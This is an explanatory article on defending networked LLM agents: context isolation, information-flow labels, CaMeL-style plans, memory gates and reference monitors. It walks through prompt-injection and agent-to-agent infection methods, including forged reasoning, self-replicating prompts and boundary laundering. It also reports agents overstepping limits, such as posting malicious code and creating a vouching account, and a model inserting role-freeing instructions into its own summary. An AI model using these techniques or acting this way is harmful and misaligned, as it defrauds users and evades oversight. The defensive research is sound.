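# Formal verification, context isolation and human monitoring as combined defences for networked LLM agents

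## Networked LLM agents and how they go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is a program in which an LLM chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment, and receives their results before choosing again. Networked agents exchange messages, delegate tasks or share memory, and may have one owner or several. They read text written by strangers, and some have power over files and bank accounts, so one misled or mistaken agent can cause harm far from where the fault began. Engineers have three main defences: restricting the text and resources that agents can access, proving that stated rules hold, and having people approve or monitor what the rules cannot settle.

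### What an agent is made of

The model only reads and writes text. The harness, the ordinary software around it, builds the model's input and acts on its output. To use a function, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that gives the function's name and the values to pass to it. The harness then runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The context is all the text in the model's input when it produces its next output. This usually includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls.

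*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop of eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip some stages, and most agents repeat the stages from action selection to observation many times in a single task. Memory is a file or database outside the loop, from which the harness copies text into later contexts. It becomes shared memory when several agents read from and write to it.

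The most common arrangement in the multi-agent systems that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed is a planner that breaks a task into steps and executors that carry them out. A message between agents is text that one agent produced and a harness placed in another agent's context. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents find and call tools, and agent-to-agent protocols such as A2A standardise how they exchange messages and delegate tasks. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that, under MCP, a model often reads a tool's description before using the tool, so whoever wrote the description can influence what the agent does even before the tool is used.

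A company might settle supplier invoices with three agents. A mail-reading agent opens incoming messages and attachments and extracts the supplier, the amount and the due date. A planning agent decides which invoices to pay and assigns the work. A payment agent can call the bank's payment function and edit the supplier register, which holds each supplier's account number. An invoice arrives that looks correct, but white text on the white background at the foot of the page states that the supplier has changed banks and gives an instruction to update the register to the account below before paying. A clerk would not see this text, but the mail-reading agent receives it with the rest of the invoice because software that extracts text from a PDF usually ignores its colour.

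The mail-reading agent cannot pay anyone, and the attacker has no access to the payment agent. The fraud works only if the hidden line passes from the mail-reading agent to the payment agent, and the payment agent still treats it as an instruction.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* describes an OpenAI test in which a user asked an agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent followed an instruction hidden in an email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

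Developers try to prevent this by wrapping each piece of text in tags that mark its role: system, user, the model's own reasoning, or tool output. Training then teaches the model to rank these roles, so that it treats tool output as information rather than instructions. But the tags and the text they enclose arrive as one stream of tokens, and nothing outside the model enforces the ranking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns developers against treating the model's response as if a robust boundary existed. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by sending commands and data separately, but a model has no separate channels for the two. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's view that, for this reason, prompt injection may never be totally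 mitigated.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how role tags affect models' internal activations. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the activations. Because the text was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. They then took a conversation that included a model's reasoning and wrapped all of it in user tags. The classifier still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning and only a 2% probability of being user text, so the style of the passages had overridden their tags.

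This matters for attacks because an attacker controls the style of the injected text. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a webpage that hid a command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command worked in 0 to 2% of attempts on all but one of the models. Adding a few lines of forged reasoning in the target model's style raised success to between 56 and 70%. Absurd arguments worked about as well, but rewriting the forged reasoning in a neutral style, with the argument intact, cut success from 61% to 10%. In a separate set of 1,000 more conventional injections, success rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

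The models in those tests date from 2025, and newer ones resist far better. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison, who tracks prompt injection, reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded in an evaluation Anthropic had commissioned of its coding agent. In June he had described a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant. These results are good, but they don't show that attacks never succeed. Even if the 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of around 0.4%, and they were hardly independent, since they came from 72 scenarios. A company that pays thousands of invoices a month, and whose attackers can keep rewording them, needs a stronger guarantee.

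### How trouble travels between agents

The instruction in the hidden line can reach the planning agent even if the mail-reading agent does not obey it. The mail-reading agent might summarise the invoice and end with "supplier asks us to update the bank account before payment". The planning agent then receives the instruction from another agent, written in that agent's usual style, and a filter on incoming mail can no longer catch it.

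In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave the first systematic demonstration of how far a malicious prompt can spread when agents forward it to one another. Their prompt had four parts: an instruction to abandon the current task, a payload with instructions for agents in different roles, a space for data collected along the way, and an instruction to copy the whole text to the next agent. They placed it in emails, PDFs and web pages, formed 360 pairs of user requests and attack phrases, and ran them through chains of agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They compared it with a similar prompt that lacked the copying instruction. When each agent saw only part of the preceding conversation, the comparison prompt often failed to get past the second agent, while the self-copying prompt continued down the chain, with a success rate about 20% lower than when all agents saw the full history.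 For data theft with full histories and longer chains, however, the simpler prompt did better, probably because self-copying gave the agents more to get right.

In the same paper, Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents with memory that met in random pairs, with one agent compromised at the start. The malicious prompt infected every agent in the town of 10 by turn 4.7 on average, and in the town of 50 by about turn 11. Each agent retrieved only its three top-scoring memories, and a model graded each memory's importance from 1 to 10. The prompt spread this fast because the attackers had added a sentence telling any model that graded memories to answer 10. GPT-4o gave the prompt 1.94 without that sentence and 10 every time with it. When the sentence was left out, the infection died out within a few turns.

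Stored text can also do damage after it has lost its suspicious wording. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) compares paired runs, one starting from toxic text and the other from neutral text. Downstream agents behaved differently in the two runs even when a classifier rated the stored memory clean. The effect was small (0.049 on the paper's measure) but statistically clear, and a check that scanned only for overtly toxic output could have missed it.

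*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) extends this work to recent models and a more ordinary setting. Each assistant belongs to one person, keeps a private memory, and reads or writes documents when its owner asks. The assistants never talk to each other and are linked only by the files people share. The researchers built 36 such workflows, with 3 to 12 assistants each, and planted one poisoned document. It contained a goal, an instruction to remember the goal, and an instruction to send every new document through the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack and returned the file. The goals ranged from a harmless preference for a soft drink to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice.

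The goal reached 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents, it reached 60 to 80% of assistants even with Luna, and some chains ran to eight hand-offs. Wiping an assistant's memory did not end an outbreak because the documents stayed in circulation. One was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. However, the researchers tuned the attack's wording separately for each model and needed 4,002 development runs to find a version that worked on Luna. The attack also relies on assistants being free to contact an unknown server, which a list of permitted destinations would prevent. In July 2026 Willison described a cruder attack of this kind on a commercial product. Håkon Måløy had demonstrated that hidden text in a source document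 could make Copilot for Word copy the same text into whatever it was drafting. Microsoft had had 144 days to work on a fix, but no mitigation covered the whole class of attack.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports more reassuring results. The researchers put one agent already converted to a cause into a team of six working on a shared coding project, and let it spread the cause by direct message. Love of whales spread widely. AI supremacy spread to Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5, and a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune. The researchers judge the risk real but currently limited. I think the two studies are compatible, because open persuasion to a strange cause is easier to recognise than a memory instruction hidden in a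 quarterly report.

Agents can pass on authority as well as text. The payment agent's job is to follow the planning agent's orders, so an attacker who misleads the planner gains its authority over the payment agent without attacking that agent directly. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate powers for them. Models seem to make the problem worse. *When Child Inherits* (2026), a study of agents that create sub-agents, cites earlier work in which models resisted malicious requests as direct injections but complied with the same requests from a peer agent.

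Paul and Nandy (2026) combined these routes into one threat model in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They listed 14 attack vectors and tested each with 50 payloads on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. The agents' system prompts already included an instruction to refuse unauthorised requests. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

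| Where the attack enters | Vectors, with success rates | Average | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Overriding instructions (22%), posing as the system (18%), redefining the task (16%) | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | Poisoned documents (48%), poisoned service responses (44%), altered data formats (38%), poisoned tool descriptions (42%) | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | Instructions in a reply (36%), flooding the context (28%), imitating system messages (34%), diverting delegation (26%) | 31% | 1.2% |
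| The coordinating agent | Misrouting tasks (32%), corrupting combined results (28%), preventing shutdown (24%) | 28% | 3.4% |

The hidden line in the invoice makes it a poisoned document, the most successful attack vector. The four defences were signed messages that record their origin, checks on text at every agent's boundary, tool access limited by role, and a detector for unusual message traffic. Paul and Nandy report that the defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the category rates in the table average closer to 3.2%.

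Both sets of figures have limitations. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are all old now, and the rate given for each vector is the highest among the three models. The payloads were also fixed, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the defences. The result for signed messages is the hardest to interpret, because a signature proves only which agent sent a message. Signing and the record of origin together cut attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%, but if the mail-reading agent has been fooled, its harness will still sign the fraudulent summary.

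### Harm with no attacker

The invoice office can lose money even without an attack. The mail-reading agent may misread a digit, the planning agent may use the figure without checking it, and a checking agent that runs on the same model may misread it in the same way. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) identify six such failure modes within a single organisation, including cascading errors, shared blind spots, and agents that reinforce one another's mistakes when they should be checking them. They conclude that testing each agent separately cannot show that the agents are safe together.

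Agents also overstep while pursuing their assigned task. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. Willison recounts that the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a real software project and created a second account to vouch for it. Those conditions were unusually permissive, but no outsider had injected anything. Agents also become more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate cheat successfully.

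Even an agent's own notes deserve some suspicion. When a context fills up, the harness may prompt the model to summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. OpenAI found that a model in training had added instructions to such a summary, telling its later self that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots. According to Willison's account, the model ignored these instructions when it resumed its task.

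### The defences and the reference monitor

Context isolation keeps untrusted or unneeded text out of the context of a model that can act on it. Execution isolation limits the files, networks and credentials an agent can use, for example by running it in a sandbox.

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets its specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what the system must or must not do. For the invoice office, the specification might forbid payments to any account outside the supplier register. The proof would cover the rules and software that handle payments, but not the language model's judgement.

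In human monitoring, people make the decisions that no rule settles in advance. They may approve or reject a proposed action before it happens, which is called escalation, or watch the agents and step in.

All three defences work better with a dependable place to stop an action. Anderson (1972) described one in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report on how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. Some of those users might be hostile, and all of them could run their own programs. The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to be completely analysed and tested.

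Anderson showed how an existing system failed to meet them. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. Testing could not replace that analysis either, because, as Anderson argued, a system's security is still unknown after a team of expert attackers fails to break in. It is sensible to read 720 failed injections the same way.

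For agents, a reference monitor sits outside the model and checks every tool call against a policy, a set of machine-readable rules that specify which actions are allowed. The old requirements, that the monitor be always invoked, tamper-proof and simple enough to analyse completely, carry over with little change. A monitor on the payment function is not always invoked if the payment agent can also open a browser and log in to the bank. It is not tamper-proof if an agent can edit the folder that holds the policy. A second language model that reviews tool calls may catch many forbidden actions, but it fails the third requirement because nobody can analyse it completely.

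Even a sound monitor relies on a trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not itself verify. Anderson's list included user identification, the machine's physical protection, the communication lines and the hardware. In the invoice office, the trusted base would include the monitor's code, the policy, the harness that sends every call through the monitor, and the supplier register. The register is the weak point because, if the payment agent may edit it, the agent can change an account number and pay the invoice without breaking the rule that payments go only to registered accounts. A better policy would also control changes to the register, perhaps with security labels, which record how trustworthy a piece of data is and stay with it when software copies it.

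Anderson also saw that networks would be harder to secure. According to the report, computers in a network accepted each other's messages on the "questionable basis" that the machine at the other end was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one of them might compromise the rest. The panel did not know how large the problem was and recommended exploratory research. The invoice office has the same problem once the supplier has its own agent that sends invoices directly to the planning agent, because the company cannot inspect or control the machine the supplier's agent runs on.

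## Separating what each agent may read

In the invoice office, the hidden instruction can reach the planning agent inside the mail-reading agent's summary. Context isolation is meant to prevent this.

Jing and colleagues identify five boundaries where isolation can fail. At the user-agent boundary, a user's text may override the developer's instructions. At the agent-tool boundary, a tool's description or output may steer the agent. At the agent-execution boundary, a model's decision may become a real action before anything checks it. At the agent-agent boundary, one agent may treat another's message as a command. At the system-environment boundary, the system as a whole meets outside content. They classify each attack by the boundary where isolation first fails, since the damage often appears elsewhere. In the invoice office, isolation first fails when a tool returns the PDF's hidden text,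 and the payment goes out two agents later. Sandboxes and restricted credentials protect the agent-execution boundary, while context isolation deals mainly with text from tools and other agents.

### Two models, one of which cannot act

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that it could act against the user at any time. An ordinary software controller handles communication between them.

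Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as $VAR1, and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display $VAR2 to the user. An instruction in the email can corrupt the summary, but no model with tools has read the email.

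Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can pass on its answer after checking that it exactly matches one of them.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build than an ordinary assistant and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also had a flaw that he learned of only two years later. If a user asks the assistant to "send Bob the document he asked for; his address is in the meeting notes", the privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Someone who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The steps then run as planned, and the document goes to the attacker.

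### A plan fixed as code

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this flaw. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the request "pay the latest invoice", the program might look like this:

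```
invoice = open_attachment("latest")
details = quarantined_model("Find supplier, amount, due date", invoice)
account = look_up_register(details.supplier)
pay(account, details.amount, details.due_date)
```

The model writes all four lines before any software opens the invoice. No line edits the supplier register, so the hidden text cannot cause an edit. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step.

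A custom interpreter then runs the program and attaches capabilities to every value, which are tags recording where the value came from and who may read it. Here `details` came from the invoice, so the interpreter treats it and anything computed from it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. In Bob's case, the policy might allow an email only to a known address and otherwise ask the user. For the invoice office, it might require that the account came from the register.

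Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date. According to Willison, the CaMeL paper concedes that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because of this burden and partly because users who must approve too many actions may start approving everything.

The policy checks also depend on correct tags, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two gaps in how CaMeL tracks them. The first involves code that does not run. For example, a program that must not reveal whether a bank balance is high might start by setting two flags to true. If the balance is high, it sets the first flag to false. If the first flag is still true, it sets the second to false. It then sends an email if the second flag is true. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would have changed the second flag, so the interpreter never marks that flag as secret,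 and the email goes out and reveals that the balance is high. The second gap is an ordinary loop around the interpreter that retries a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and unlimited retries can reveal the rest bit by bit.

Garby and colleagues built a harness to close such gaps. They used the proof language Lean to prove that labelled data cannot influence results it should not reach, except by affecting whether a program finishes. An agent running on the harness withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks.

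Those tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and Slack tasks and a set of attacks hidden in the data that tools return. CaMeL blocks these attacks very well, but later reruns suggest that it leaves many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a competing defence, reports an adapted rerun of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present, and 31% of tasks under attack. The competing defence completed 59 of the 97. This rerun by a competitor may understate how many tasks CaMeL can complete, because CaMeL has to know the format of each tool's output in advance and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave this out. But Garby and colleagues also found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Those checks protect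 Bob's document, so a completion rate measured without them overstates what a user of the full defence would get.

### Labels and the join rule

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present a different approach, a system called FIDES. FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which a model chooses one tool call at a time, and attaches a security label to every piece of data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the two-model pattern because both keep untrusted text away from the planner.

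A label can have an integrity part, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which is either public or secret or else lists the people who may read the data. An ordering, written ⊑, defines the directions in which data may move. Trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. For sets of readers, each set comes below its subsets, because data may lose readers as it moves but may not gain them.

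When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. In practice, the result is untrusted if either part is untrusted, and only people who may read both parts may read the result. Suppose an agent in the invoice office combines an entry from the supplier register with an incoming invoice:

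```
register entry:  (trusted,   {bookkeeper, director, auditor})
invoice:         (untrusted, {bookkeeper, auditor, supplier})
join:            (untrusted, {bookkeeper, auditor})
```

The supplier may read its own invoice but not the office's internal entry, so the agent must not send the supplier text that combines the two. If the policy requires trusted data for consequential actions, the agent also must not make a payment based on that text.

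The rule is strict when applied to language models. Nobody can tell which part of a context influenced a model's output, so Costa and colleagues label the output with the join of the labels of everything in the context. One untrusted email would therefore taint every later decision in the conversation. FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. If adding a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the harness stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name and any trusted fields. The model can call a quarantined model to process the variable, or read it directly, in which case the context takes the stricter label.

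The join rule also causes a problem in the four-line payment plan. The register is trusted, but the name used to look up the account came from the untrusted invoice, so the account number becomes untrusted too. A policy that required a fully trusted account number would block every payment that began with an emailed invoice, so the office has to accept any account found in the register. An attacker then cannot direct money to an account outside the register, but may still get the wrong registered supplier paid.

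Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off and none with them on. Hiding text from the planner prevented most of the injections, but the planner could still choose to open a variable and be misled by it, and only the checks stopped the resulting actions. Preventing every injection also depended on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a real office would not have that information.

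FIDES tracks data that moves from one place to another, but it deliberately does not stop an observer from inferring secrets from the order in which an agent calls its tools. Preventing this would have ruled out most useful behaviour after an agent had read anything secret.

### Messages from one agent to another

A system can be unsafe even when each of its agents is isolated correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted a line in the database asking for the data to be emailed to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator followed the same plans with or without the planted line, because neither planner saw it. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary, including the planted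 line, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted line as an instruction and added a step that emailed the data out.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, since untrusted data becomes trusted merely by passing from one agent to another. They also proved a general result for agents that form a tree, with each parent calling its children as tools. If any tool returns untrusted data, and agents may put tool results into their messages, some request will let that data alter a plan. This can happen with only two agents, when a parent asks a child to fetch something, receives the result, and calls the child again with a message that contains it.

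Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into two channels. One carries an instruction written by the parent's planner, and the other carries named values. The child's planner sees the names but not the contents. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and each value keeps its tags as it moves. In the invoice office, the planning agent would send "pay this supplier the given amount", with the supplier and the amount as hidden values, so the payment agent's planner would never see the supplier's words.

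To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents under a coordinator. They ran each model 949 times under attack in each arrangement.

| Model | No isolation | CaMeL in each agent | Separate channels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
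| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Boundary laundering explained every attack that succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL on its own. However, most of the improvement in the average comes from two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no isolation at all. The attacks were fixed in advance, so GPT-5.5's result is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who adapts. The case for separate channels therefore rests more on the proof than on the last 0.2 points. The proof assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, and multi-CaMeL inherits the gap that Garby and colleagues found with code that does not run. The proof also covers only trees of agents, not agents that message each other freely or write to a shared memory.

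Hidden values work as long as the planning agent does not need them, but it often does. For example, it cannot decide what to do with a document without information on whether the document is an invoice or a reminder. A typed message can provide this information while restricting what the field can contain. The mail-reading agent could be limited to reporting one of eight values: new invoice, credit note, reminder, statement, payment query, change of bank details, duplicate, or other. The harness, rather than the model, would reject anything else.

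A choice among eight values carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which is too little to hold the attacker's instruction. The eight digits of a British account number alone take nearly 27 bits. Costa and colleagues build the same idea into FIDES by adding a data type to each label, so that a yes-or-no answer extracted from an untrusted email is labelled as holding one bit. A policy may then let that answer influence an action while refusing free text from the same email.

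An attacker can still cause harm through a three-bit field. The hidden line could make the mail-reading agent report a duplicate as a new invoice, and the office would pay twice. It could also make the agent report a change of bank details. If the office responds to that value by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, the attack only wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time. But the attack succeeds if the response is to copy the new account number from the document into the register, because a developer has already written the harmful instruction into the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes attacks of this kind on agents that operate a computer screen, and calls them branch steering. A designer using typed fields therefore has to consider what would happen if an attacker could choose any of the eight values.

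The other fields need the same treatment. A supplier field that accepts only names from a register of 500 holds about 9 bits. It can still name the wrong supplier, but not one outside the register. An amount of up to seven digits in pence holds about 23 bits, which is too few to carry a sentence, though the amount can still be false. The message should have no field for an account number, since the payment function can read it from the register.

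These limits also apply to each message separately, so a thousand invoices a month, at three bits each, carry 3,000 bits. That total matters little for smuggling in instructions if the planner starts each invoice with a fresh context, but it matters for leaking secrets, as the retry loop in CaMeL showed. Garby and colleagues object that when FIDES admits a small value under its exception, nobody can tell from that run whether the value was a harmless answer or a leak. There is little evidence on how well the exception works in practice. Costa and colleagues left restricted outputs out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks did not need them.

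### Plans that depend on what is read

If the isolation software works as intended, untrusted text cannot alter the plan, but the data may still be false and the plan may still be a bad one. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists data isolation as one of four conditions for a secure action. The agent must also be pursuing an authorised objective, the action must serve that objective, and the instructions must come from an authorised source.

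The guarantee is also a problem when the plan ought to change. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue on a software project. The agent finds that the issue depends on another and sensibly decides to summarise both. Text it read has changed its task, which is also how a prompt injection works. The paper distinguishes the two cases by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. A program written in advance can take these into account only if its author foresaw the case.

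Costa and colleagues made this precise. They call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data turn out to be, and data-dependent if the right calls vary with the data. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" is data-independent. "Add a meeting to my calendar if one of my emails asks for one" is not. FIDES can handle the second by extracting a single yes or no, but many real tasks need more than that. The loss of completed work follows the share of data-dependent tasks fairly closely:

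| AgentDojo tasks | Share that is data-dependent | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 44% | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 43% | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Banking suffers badly because many of its tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Paying an invoice is a similar task. The software receives both genuine and fraudulent bills as outside documents that request a payment.

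Some of the loss comes from weak models and should shrink as models improve. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 handled the variables better. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same trend with a coordinator and four specialist agents answering questions about industrial equipment. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding separate channels lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. An office that already accepts the loss from isolating each agent has little reason to leave the messages between them unprotected.

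The remaining failures came mostly from committing to a plan too early. Some tasks needed an extra step that became apparent only after a tool had returned its result, and the fixed program did not include it. In others, a specialist agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a close match. The coordinator's program used the substitute because its planner never saw the answer. In the invoice office, the same mistake could lead the system to pay last month's amount with no attacker involved. Isolation can make this kind of mistake more likely because it stops the planner from noticing a mismatch that a clerk would spot immediately.

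Other results vary widely with the kind of task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that agents operating a screen kept up to 57% of their performance, counting the best of five attempts, when a planner had to commit to a single plan in advance. CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks that change as the agent works, according to Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *PerMIT*. Isolation with a fixed plan suits repetitive work whose steps a developer can list in advance, and paying routine invoices from known suppliers is a good candidate. It suits open-ended research or troubleshooting much less well.

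### Memory that outlasts the session

Isolation within one task is not enough when agents keep memories. For example, the mail-reading agent might save a note that a supplier has a new account number. Three weeks later, the planning agent could retrieve the note with no invoice in view and nothing to show that the number came from a stranger. In Trojan Hippo, an attack that researchers also use as a benchmark, one untrusted tool result plants dormant text in an agent's memory, and the text takes effect in a later session.

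PerMIT, which Jiang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and Stony Brook University released in October 2026, extends the two-model pattern to stored text. Its harness marks everything that arrives from tools, web pages or files as untrusted, and keeps the mark when the text is stored in memory. The model that plans and acts receives these entries only as opaque names. A quarantined reader without tools can search the full store for it. To read an entry, or to use it in a sensitive tool call, the planning model must send it through a confirmation gate. The gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model accepts or rejects the value. An accepted value becomes readable, so the planning model can revise its plan in response, which CaMeL does not allow.

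Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. The first, action integrity, states that every value passed to a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what someone accepted at the gate for that tool. The second, reasoning integrity, states that the agent behaves identically in two runs, however much the hidden memory differs, if the user types the same things, the random choices are the same, and the gate and other displays show the same content and record the same decisions. An attacker can therefore influence the agent only through something that appeared in the record of displays, where a reviewer had a chance to see it.

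Lean has checked both theorems for a single user, for any strategy the agent might follow and any content the attacker might plant. Only people have checked the proofs for some extensions, including the full treatment of confirming many items at once and of runs that start partway through, and for everything about sharing memory between users. Lean also cannot show that a deployed harness matches the model in the proof or that whoever is at the gate makes good decisions, so both are part of the trusted base.

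In tests on Trojan Hippo with four models, no attack succeeded when the planning model reviewed its own requests or when either of two small models reviewed them. Even with a gate that accepted every request, only 10% of attacks succeeded on two of the models and none on the other two. The agents also remained useful, scoring between 79 and 90 out of 100 across seven memory abilities when they reviewed their own requests. The reported attack rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per setting. Zero successes in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

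A person who accepts a value at the gate may also be approving more than they realise. Acceptance approves the value for that tool permanently, whatever the task, purpose or accompanying values. Once a bookkeeper has confirmed a supplier's account number for the payment function, the agent can reuse that number there without asking again, even to pay a different supplier's invoice. Preventing this would require a separate policy that links each account to its owner.

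When several users share a memory, PerMIT promotes an entry once enough different users have accepted it for a given tool, and others may then use it with that tool without a fresh check. A rejection freezes promotion and sends the entry to a panel of later users. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a poisoned entry has at most a 0.9% chance of promotion per attempt, given the reviewer accuracy they assume for their main example. The risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when they run on the same model. In a live test with up to 90 agents, where each community used a single model family to write and review entries, none of 12 planted attacks was promoted. The researchers wrote those attacks in advance, and they leave open how well PerMIT would work against someone who keeps rewording an entry until the reviewers accept it.

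## Confining what each agent can reach

Context isolation controls which text a model reads, but not what a program does once the model starts it. Suppose the invoice office lets its payment agent run code to match bank statements against paid invoices, and the agent issues the command `python match.py`. A check on the command can examine only the file name. The script can read every file that the agent's account can open, start other programs, and connect to any server the machine can reach. It may also load a third-party package, so reading the script may not reveal everything it does.

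In execution isolation, the operating system or a virtual machine enforces limits on the running program, whatever the command that started it looked like. The sandbox for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the sandbox's limits also cover any scripts, programs and subprocesses that a command starts.

### Files, network access and credentials

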